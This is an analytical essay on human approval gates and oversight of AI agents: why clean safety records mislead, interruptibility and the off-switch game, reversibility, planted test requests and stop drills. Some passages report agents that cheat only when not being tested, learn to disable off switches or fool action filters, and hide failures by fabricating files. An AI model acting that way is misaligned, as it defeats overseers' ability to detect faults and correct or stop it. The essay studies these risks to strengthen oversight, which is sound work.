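Banks have met the same difficulty, even with far more data. International rules required banks that used their own models to estimate the annual loss they would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Böcker and Klüppelberg calculate that this loss is about 524 times the most likely size of a bank's largest loss in a year if the tail index is 1.2, but about 15,500 times if the index is 0.8. Both values are realistic, since an analysis they cite found indices from about 0.7 to 1.7 in real bank losses.

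A CVaR from a simulation can look far more certain than this. Duffey's confidence interval for the aggressive policy is less than 0.2 wide, but it covers only the simulation's random error. If the chance of conditions turning bad were 3 per cent per step instead of 2, the exact CVaR would be 48.7 instead of 47.4, well outside the interval. At 1 per cent, it would be 43.5.

Other risk scores don't measure losses. Karim and colleagues give their warehouse robot a residual risk of 2,563,283, but they state that their scores are not calibrated to money or physical damage and serve only for comparison. Their score is proportional to the frequency of threats, so cutting that frequency tenfold cuts the score tenfold. Like an average loss, the score would not reflect the smaller improvement in the extreme cases.

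Risk estimates made by listing the ways a system can fail and assigning each a probability have been too optimistic in the past. Sornette and colleagues calculate that such methods underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Fitting a curve to past losses can fail too. Wheatley and colleagues find that the largest radiation releases don't lie on the same curve as the smaller ones, possibly because accidents above a certain size enter a runaway phase. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents in their data. The total losses recorded by February 2011, over more than six decades, were therefore less than half of the total a month later.

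## Why a working gate does not show that a system is aligned

The safety record of an AI system behind an approval gate reflects the combined policy of the system and the humans who refuse some of its harmful actions. An aligned system, in the usual sense, is one whose own policy pursues what people want. A company therefore cannot conclude from a good safety record alone that its system is aligned.

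Duffey instead defines alignment as a property of the external behaviour that a policy produces, and allows human input to be part of the policy, so a gate can help make a system aligned. The disagreement is partly about words, but anyone who calls the combined system aligned still needs to know what happens when the human part fails.

### The gate leaves the proposals unchanged

A gate changes which actions run, but the system will go on proposing the same ones unless somebody uses the refusals to change it. Suppose a system attempts ten harmful actions a year and the gate catches 90 per cent, so one is carried out. With no change in the system, that total rises to 3.25 if a quarter of the work bypasses the gate, and to 6.25 if the reviewer is also overloaded and catches only half of the harmful actions that still reach review.

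In a simulation in *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent to cross a grid to a goal, froze its policy, and then put lava in three places along its usual route. A separate layer learned when to ask for help, while a simulated human learned when to step in and replace the next move with a random safe one. With both in place, the agent reached the goal without touching the lava. The frozen policy still leads through all three lava regions, so the agent would be in danger again as soon as the extra layer was removed.

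It is fair to judge a system by what it would do without its safeguards, because the bypassed prompts and late interventions described earlier suggest that few organisations can guarantee that a gate will always be in place and its reviewers always prompt and attentive. Nobody calls a car unsafe because it would crash without brakes, and a system's proposals would likewise matter much less if an organisation could give that guarantee.

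### One record, several explanations

The number of visible harms is the number of attempts multiplied by the share the gate misses. One harm a year could therefore come from a system that attempts ten, with a gate that catches 90 per cent, or from a system that attempts about 1.16, with reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent, as in Anthropic's tester study. Without their gates, the first system would cause ten harms a year and the second about 1.16.

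A record with no harms is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one system attempts one harmful action a year and another attempts ten, with the attempts occurring at random.

| | Chance of a clean year, one attempt | Chance of a clean year, ten attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 37% | 0.005% | 8,100 to 1 |
| Gate catching 90% | 90% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 |

A better gate makes a clean record weaker evidence about the system behind it. Without a gate, a clean year is very strong evidence that the system is the safer of the two. With a good gate, the evidence is weak because even the more dangerous system has a clean year more than a third of the time.

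A log of refusals can fill much of this gap. In the example with one harm a year, the 90 per cent gate would refuse nine harmful requests a year, while the weaker one would refuse about one every six years. But someone has to work out which refused requests were harmful. The log also leaves out harmful requests that the reviewer approved and whose effects nobody noticed.

### Actions the reviewer cannot judge

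Suppose a reviewer sees 100 harmful requests. The reviewer understands 95 of them and catches 95 per cent of those. The other five involve something the reviewer has never heard of, such as Windows junctions, and all five get through. The overall catch rate is still about 90 per cent. A system could behave well in every area the reviewer understands and badly in the one the reviewer doesn't, and neither the catch rate nor the refusals would show it.

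The same happens when a reviewer has the facts but misjudges them, for example by believing that an agent can safely read stored passwords. Rest and fewer prompts would help a tired reviewer, but they wouldn't correct this mistake, and neither would a second reviewer with the same training.

Developers can close such gaps by learning from accidents. After one accident with linked folders, a developer will probably check for links and catch a larger share of those requests. This works only for harms that are visible and small enough to recover from, which excludes some of the worst harms.

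### Training on approvals

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, so a reviewer's mistakes can change the system itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and the approval counts as a success in training. The system then produces more plans that are confident, simplified and easy to skim, which makes careful review less likely next time.

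Suppose an honest report of a failed task is approved half the time, and a polished report that hides the failure is approved 90 per cent of the time. Training on approvals alone will then favour hiding the failure, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, but they present this training loop as a risk and don't measure it.

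*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes something similar in a very small simulation. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulator or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. In the simulator, it earns 0 points for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 points respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulator. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, and it loses 3 points.

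Langlois and Everitt trained agents 100 times with each of four learning methods, and each method produced the same behaviour every time. The average scores below follow from the rules. The last row shows an honest agent for comparison.

| Learning method | Usual choice | In the simulator | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
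| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Honest agent) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those that score best, produced an agent that cheated only when it was not being tested. The supervisor never had to stop it, so it had a perfect record. The Q-learning agent tried to cheat openly, and the supervisor stopped it in nine runs out of ten. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably better despite its lower score, because the overseer can tell from its open cheating that something is wrong with the scoring.

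This simulation shows that a method can find such a strategy just by optimizing for a higher score. But the supervisor had a predictable weakness, and the result doesn't show how often large AI systems behave this way. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a program that filtered its actions.

### What an agent learns from interruptions

The way the Q-learning agent calculates the value of its actions kept it from learning to avoid the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate how interruptions can distort what an agent learns with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. If half of its outdoor work earns nothing, carrying is worth only about 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot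 learns to stay inside. The person meant only to protect the robot but also taught it that carrying boxes was less important.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain why simple ways to stop a robot from blocking its interruption button can fail. If developers hide the button from the robot's sensors, the robot may still discover that it gets more reward after locking a door, which keeps people from reaching the button. Developers could give the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses when interrupted, but too little leaves it with a reason to block the button, and too much gives it a reason to seek interruptions. Riedl and Harrison propose switching the robot's sensors to a simulation during an interruption, so that it keeps getting reward there.

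Orseau and Armstrong instead look for learning methods that interruptions don't bias. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning can meet this standard. After each step, it moves its estimate of an action's value towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

where γ (gamma) is the weight given to the future. The related method Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but nine times in ten a person forces the agent to take one worth 0. With γ close to 1, Q-learning still uses a value of about 10, while Sarsa uses about 1 on average.

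The proof for Q-learning requires bounded rewards, learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, so the chance of obeying an interruption has to rise slowly. The reward and the next situation depend on which action runs, not on who chose it. Interruptions therefore change how often the agent takes each action but not what it learns from taking it, and its value estimates settle at the same values as without interruptions.

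Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample for the learning algorithm Sarsa. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving to a place where a person may interrupt it. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If a person interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa's value estimates include the effect of interruptions, so the agent stays where nobody can interrupt it. Safe Sarsa, a modified version, avoids this by updating its estimates with the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen next.

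Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any rule that changes an agent's actions. The equation that Q-learning solves contains no term for such a rule, so its solution is the same with or without one. Methods that maximise total reward directly do take the rule into account. In one test, Q-learning did not learn to disable an off switch, while evolution strategies and the ordinary form of Sarsa did.

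An agent that ignores changes to its actions can fail to avoid harmful ones. In another test, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later moves partly random. The Q-learning agent drank it, while the agents that had disabled the off switch avoided it.

With several agents, it isn't enough for each one to use a safe method. In an example by El Mhamdi and colleagues, a passenger named Adam is afraid to brake when another car is close behind. His braking slows both cars, so the car behind learns to follow too closely. This incurs a small penalty but keeps Adam from braking, even though he still has full control of his car.

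El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't arise if every agent can see what all the others did, explores enough, and uses a learning rule like Q-learning's. Each agent can then attribute a result to the right combination of actions. An agent that sees only its own actions can't do this. For example, if two agents earn a point whenever they make the same choice, and someone forces one of them to choose differently, the other lowers its estimate of a good choice.

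Such agents can still learn safely if they receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and discard those steps. The proof assumes that interruption depends only on the situation and the actions, not on what happens next. Discarding interrupted steps therefore doesn't distort the outcomes in the remaining steps the way discarding steps based on their outcomes would.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether developers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust a policy directly to raise its score, and developers often use them to fine-tune language models. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

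Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions won't spoil a good goal, but they assume that the designer has already given the agent the correct reward. In the supervisor experiment, the Q-learning agent accepted every intervention but still tried to exploit the flaw every time.

### Why a system might want to be stopped

Q-learning's indifference to the off switch comes from a term missing from an equation, but a system could also accept the switch because it expects the human to know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

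Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that an action is worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, asking is worth an average of 0.7 × 10, or 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore prefers to ask.

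Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, or 7 − 13e, so it is better than acting only if e is below 46 per cent. When the robot is more certain, a lower rate of human error is enough to make asking worse than acting.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect human | Asking is better if human error is below |
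|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

Real reviewers may wrongly approve actions more often than they wrongly refuse them, or the reverse. In the 70 per cent case, asking is worth about 1.6, barely more than acting without asking, if the human refuses 13.6 per cent of bad actions and 3 per cent of good ones. If the human refuses 13.6 per cent of both, asking is worth 0.86, and even a robot devoted to the human's interests would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which is more favourable to oversight. They give a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone who should not have an off switch.

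Later papers on the game pay more attention to what each side knows. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human knows the action's value and the robot has only a belief about it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that the robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

With a coding agent, the human may be the one who lacks information. Suppose the good and bad versions of an action look identical to a sensible reviewer, who knows only that the odds are 70 per cent good and 30 per cent bad. The reviewer approves every time because the average value is positive. Asking is then worth 1, the same as acting without asking, even though the reviewer has made no error of judgement. If asking also causes a delay, the agent has a reason not to ask.

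Overman and Bayati extend the game to many steps. At each step, the system chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can step in only if the system asks, so oversight depends on the system's willingness to ask. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the system benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off.

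The proof splits each side's total reward into a shared part and a part that depends only on the other side's behaviour. If the system gains by changing its own behaviour, the gain must come from the shared part, so the human receives it too. The proof also requires that the part of the human's reward that isn't shared doesn't shrink when the system asks less often, which rules out a human who benefits from being asked.

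The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both sides the same reward, but then the result is true by definition. If their rewards each differ from a common one by up to κ (kappa) per step, the human can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ). With the γ of 0.99 used in the lava example, that is 400κ. In the worst case, a difference of 0.125 per step would therefore lead to a loss of 50, the penalty for stepping in lava.

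Overman and Bayati also prove that the two sides can reach complete safety with as little oversight as possible, provided there is a list of unsafe actions for every situation and some way of working together that avoids them all. A designer who could write that list would already have solved much of the problem. In the lava test, the simulated human could always recognise danger. In a second test, with realistic office and household tasks, a language model played the human.

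### The case for oversight without proof

People usually install a gate to limit damage, not to prove anything about a system, and a gate that cuts ten harms a year to one does so whether or not the system is aligned. The developer can still use all ten harmful attempts to correct the system, but learns about them from nine refusals and one accident instead of ten accidents. If the corrections take a year, the gate prevents nine accidents in the meantime.

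Accepting correction is part of what many people mean by alignment. Researchers call this corrigibility, which Overman and Bayati define as an agent's willingness to permit human intervention or shutdown. A 2016 post from the research institute MIRI, *new paper safely interruptible agents*, presents Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility. Corrigibility is valuable because it lets people repair a system's other faults, including ones nobody foresaw. But people still have to notice those faults, and the Q-learning agent shows that a system can accept every correction without sharing its overseers' aims.

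This case for oversight is strong, but it assumes that the overseer stays competent while the developer improves the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Suppose corrections reduce a system's harmful attempts from ten a year to five, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 per cent to 60. Harms would rise from one a year to two, even though the system had become safer.

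Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions partway through a long plan. They also doubt that training on human preferences will remove the need for oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. Rather than giving up on oversight, they recommend measures such as breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI.

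How long a gate keeps reducing risk depends on how quickly agents wear reviewers down, which has to be measured. Suppose a reviewer used to refuse nine of the ten harmful requests a system made each year, and now refuses only three requests a year. The system may be making fewer harmful requests, the reviewer may have become careless, or the system may have learned to make harmful requests look harmless. To help tell these explanations apart, evaluators can plant plainly harmful requests and count how many the reviewer catches. They can also have someone with more time and information carefully audit the requests the reviewer approved.

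| Explanation for the drop to three refusals | Planted requests caught | Harmful approvals an audit would find, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The system now makes only 3.3 harmful requests a year | 90% | 0.3 |
| The reviewer now catches only 30% | 30% | 7 |
| The system now disguises two thirds of its harmful requests | 90% | 7 |

Without an audit, planted requests can't show whether a system has improved or is deceptive. An audit also needs planted requests to separate a deceptive system from a careless reviewer. Even both together would fail if the auditor shared the reviewer's blind spots. They could also fail if the system could detect when someone was checking, because it could then misbehave only when unchecked, like the agent that cheated only outside the simulator.

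A more direct test of the feedback loop would train two copies of a system, one on ordinary approvals and the other on approvals that auditors had corrected. If the first copy then got more harmful requests approved than the second, the training would be the likely cause. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors and audits, but they report no trial of either with AI agents.

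## Where to place the human, and how to measure the result

For each kind of action, an organisation has to decide whether to require approval, let the agent act while someone stands by to stop it, or withhold permission altogether. It can then use planted requests and audits to measure how well reviewers catch harmful actions.

### Gate, override or forbid

Let q be the chance that an action is harmful and S its severity. An override leaves a share h of the harm, because the person is too slow, the stop fails or nobody can restore what was lost. The average loss per action is then q × S × h. Adding a gate with catch rate c removes a share c of that loss but makes every action wait, at a cost w. The gate is therefore worth adding if

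q × S × h × c > w

Suppose one deletion command in 1,000 is a mistake that takes 1,000 hours to repair, so q × S is one hour.

- If the deletion is instant and permanent, h is 1. A gate that catches 90 per cent of mistakes saves 54 minutes per command, so it is worthwhile if each wait costs less than that.
- With the 13.6 per cent catch rate from Anthropic's tester study, the gate saves only about eight minutes per command.
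- If staff can restore the data 95 times in 100, h is 0.05, and even the 90 per cent gate saves less than three minutes.

With both safeguards in place, a loss of q × S × h × (1 − c) remains. If that is more than the action is worth, the agent should not have the permission. The same applies if a single missed case could ruin the organisation, however small the average loss. This gives a simple rule:

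- Gate an action if nobody can undo its harm, or if the harm arrives faster than people can respond.
- Allow it under an override if the harm is slow or reversible.
- Forbid it if the remaining risk is still too high.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that the harder an action's effects are to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs. But more review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the harm, so some actions belong in the forbidden group.

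### When an action is really reversible

Whether an override is enough often depends on whether the action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message therefore doesn't undo sending it if an outsider has already read it.

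Restoring an old copy can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. Merging the two versions kept that work but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how hard their actions are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only actions, and 115 in the highest, which covers sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and people may disagree about them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, he gave 75 the same class as the draft and 67 a higher one.

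They also applied their rules to recorded agent runs. The rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, or for roughly a fifth of the agent's actions. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the rules would have required approval for that action in all 29. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have required it in 18. The original rules covered the other 11 only because they treat retrieving a web page as a possible leak. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused any of these actions.

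### The cost of waiting

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Some of that time is presumably spent waiting for new instructions rather than approvals. But removing all of it would make the sessions five times as fast, so companies have a strong incentive to remove gates.

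Waiting for approval can do harm. Suppose a security agent sees what looks like ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for ransom, on a server. Each minute of delay costs $1,000 if the attack is real, and wrongly cutting off the server costs $5,000. If approval takes 18 minutes and the reviewer then decides correctly, cutting off the server at once is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above 22 per cent. If approval takes two minutes, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

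Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent does harm by acting immediately. It mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. Their example policy lets the agent isolate machines outside the live service without approval, requires two people to approve action against customer-facing services, and forbids the agent to revoke credentials across a whole organisation. Under this policy, an agent can take a small, reversible protective step immediately and ask before doing anything larger.

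### Five actions

Consider an agent that helps run a small software company. The table applies the rule to five things it might do.

| Action | Harm left after an override | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | None from the reading itself, but the contents could leak later | Allow, except for passwords and keys |
| Editing code | Little, if the company keeps every earlier version | Allow in a separate copy, and gate the release to customers |
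| Sending email | Nearly all, once someone outside has read it | Gate messages to outsiders |
| Paying an invoice | Most, once the payment has settled | Allow small payments to known suppliers up to a daily limit, and gate the rest |
| Deleting a database | All, within seconds | Forbid permanent deletion, and gate deletion that stays recoverable for a week |

Other classifications are broadly similar. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts file changes as reversible if they are held in memory until someone confirms them. It does not count sent emails as reversible, or deletions from storage that the agent's software doesn't control. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats completed financial settlements as irreversible.

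The company can also change an action so that it needs less supervision. If the system holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, someone can still cancel them, so an override may be enough for routine messages.

An action's name isn't always enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call functions that do more than read. Context matters too, so their software asks for approval before an agent that has read data sends anything to a destination not on an approved list.

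Forbidding an action means removing the agent's ability to perform it, not just instructing the agent against it. At PocketOS, an access token without deletion rights would have saved the database even if nobody had been watching the agent.

### Lowering severity without better judgement

Spending limits, staged releases and rollback reduce the damage from harmful actions that reviewers miss.

Suppose the agent can spend at most €500 per payment and €2,000 a day, and staff check the account every three days. Mistaken payments can then cost at most €6,000 between checks. The per-payment limit alone wouldn't ensure this, because the agent could make many small payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, recommends similar caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how much computing they can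 use. These caps limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them.

A staged release gives a change to a few users before everyone else. Suppose a faulty update goes to 100 of a company's 10,000 customers, then to 1,000 and finally to all of them. If staff have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fault at each of the first two stages, it reaches 640 customers on average. But one faulty update in 25 still reaches all 10,000, so CVaR over the worst 5 per cent falls only to 8,200. The improvement is smaller if staff who miss a fault at the first stage are likely to miss it again at the second.

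Rollback undoes harm after it has happened, if the earlier state can be restored. Few agents seem to support it well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Rollback of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is even rarer.

### Can an agent repair the damage?

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied whether agents can clean up after harm has occurred. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew up eight criteria from the answers, including speed, thoroughness, likelihood of success and avoidance of new harm.

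They then collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention.

To test recovery in practice, Li and colleagues built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual computer where an agent has already caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to put things right. They compared three versions, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

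- The base agent worked without help.
- In the rubric version, the system generated ten plans, and another language model chose one using the eight criteria.
- In the trained version, a small model that had learned from the 1,130 comparisons chose among ten plans.

People compared complete recovery attempts by different versions, and Li and colleagues converted their choices into ratings like those used in chess. The trained version scored 120 points above the base agent, which means people would prefer its attempt about 67 per cent of the time. The rubric version scored 75 points above the base agent, so people would prefer its attempt about 61 per cent of the time. The advantage was clearest when agents had only 15 steps.

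These ratings don't show how much harm the agents undid, because people could prefer one attempt to another even if both left most of the damage in place. People also disagreed about what makes a good plan. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study also assumes that someone has already detected the harm. Even then, some harm cannot be undone. In one task, an agent had shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. The recovering agent deleted the message, checked who had access and shared the file in the right channel, but anyone who had opened the file in the meantime would still have seen the information.

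### What a second check adds

Organisations often use several checks, such as a classifier followed by a human reviewer. Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their mistakes are independent. The same is true of the failure rates of separate stop mechanisms.

The next table starts from the classifier's miss rate of 11 per cent in the tester study and shows what different reviewers would add.

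| Second check | Share of the classifier's misses it catches | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.0% |
| Reviewer who catches 90%, independent mistakes | 90% | 1.1% |
| Average tester, independent mistakes | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Average tester, as measured | 5% | 10.4% |
| Any reviewer with the same blind spots | 0% | 11.0% |

A second check should therefore be tested on the cases the first one misses. Its catch rate on all harmful requests can be misleading if it mostly catches requests the first check also catches.

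Checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information or methods. For example, a reviewer might compare a payment with the original order, while ordinary code enforces the spending limit. A second language model reading the same request may repeat the first one's mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that AI evaluators can make errors that correlate with those of the agents they judge.

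### Testing reviewers with planted requests

Other industries already check people's performance by mixing test cases with real ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers at AI companies. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way. They say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

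A small test can expose a bad reviewer. A reviewer who misses half of all harmful requests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. Showing that a reviewer is very good takes far more cases. If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 cases, so a reviewer must catch 299 out of 299 to support a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

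| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a reviewer sees 100 requests a day and one is planted, reaching 299 planted requests takes more than a working year. Planting more each day would speed up the test but make harmful requests unrealistically common, which could keep the reviewer more alert than usual. Testing 20 reviewers together would take about 15 working days, but the average could hide one careless reviewer. The planted requests also have to differ, because results from 299 copies of one request are weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a different one.

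Even a realistic test may overstate performance. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past cases as well, after someone with enough time has worked out the right answer. Comparing that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload shows how much they miss because of the workload.

### Why ordinary cases say little about the worst ones

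A test of ordinary harmful requests contains few severe ones. Suppose one harmful request in 100 is severe, and a reviewer misses all of those but catches everything else. The reviewer's overall miss rate is 1 per cent, and a test of 299 random cases would contain about three severe ones on average. The reviewer would have a 5 per cent chance of passing without a miss, because that is the chance that the test includes no severe cases.

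If losses follow the Pareto distribution used earlier, with a tail index of 1.5, the largest 1 per cent of losses make up about 22 per cent of the total. A gate that stopped 99 per cent of harmful requests could therefore still let through more than a fifth of the expected loss, if the requests it missed were the most damaging ones.

Severe cases need their own test, with enough planted requests to support a separate miss rate. These requests should resemble the severe failures the organisation fears, including harm that builds up over several steps and harm that the prompt doesn't make obvious. A clearly labelled command to delete everything is probably too easy to spot. Even a good test can't cover kinds of disaster that nobody has thought of.

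### Measuring the stop and the workload

For an override, the most useful time to measure is from the start of a fault until the harm stops. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that, so an effective stop took almost three hours even though review began within 18 minutes.

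The 95th percentile of the time taken to stop the system is more informative than the average because it reflects slow responses. If a team runs 59 independent drills, it can be 95 per cent confident that the slowest one took at least as long as the true 95th percentile. A drill in which the stop never works counts as the slowest possible result. The drills should include nights and weekends, and the team should also report the slowest time, since the percentile does not show how long the slowest 5 per cent take.

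The team should test each stop channel separately with the others switched off, because otherwise a working phone app could hide a broken emergency command. A drill succeeds only if it ends every process and removes the agent's access; a message that the agent has stopped is not enough. By the same arithmetic, 59 successful drills in a row support a failure rate below 5 per cent.

Reviewers' workload affects what share of errors they catch and how quickly they respond. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the load gets too high, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

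Incidents can overwhelm a review team that copes well in normal times. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take almost two years. The company could presumably work faster in an emergency, and it could measure how much faster by running a drill.

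### What laws and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to stop the system and to override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules require a way to intervene and a person to use it, but they set no minimum catch rate or maximum response time. Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard by judging oversight on how much it reduces harm. Regulators or courts could still interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight reduces harm.

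The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the duties postponed. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

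An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to voluntary guidance on managing AI agents. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It also recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent without the agent being able to interfere. This is close to the placement rule, but the guidance also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have performed reliably. An agent's record doesn't measure how well the reviewers perform, and it may make the agent look safer than it is if it comes from actions that passed through a good gate.

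The framework by Reid and colleagues is also voluntary, but it comes closest to requiring a measured effect. It recommends planting failures among approval requests, measuring whether reviewers catch them, and giving reviewers the authority to stop agents or roll back their actions. It doesn't set a pass mark. Pistillo and colleagues propose going further by having AI companies report to the US government the share of planted flaws that escape detection and the time taken to fix problems.
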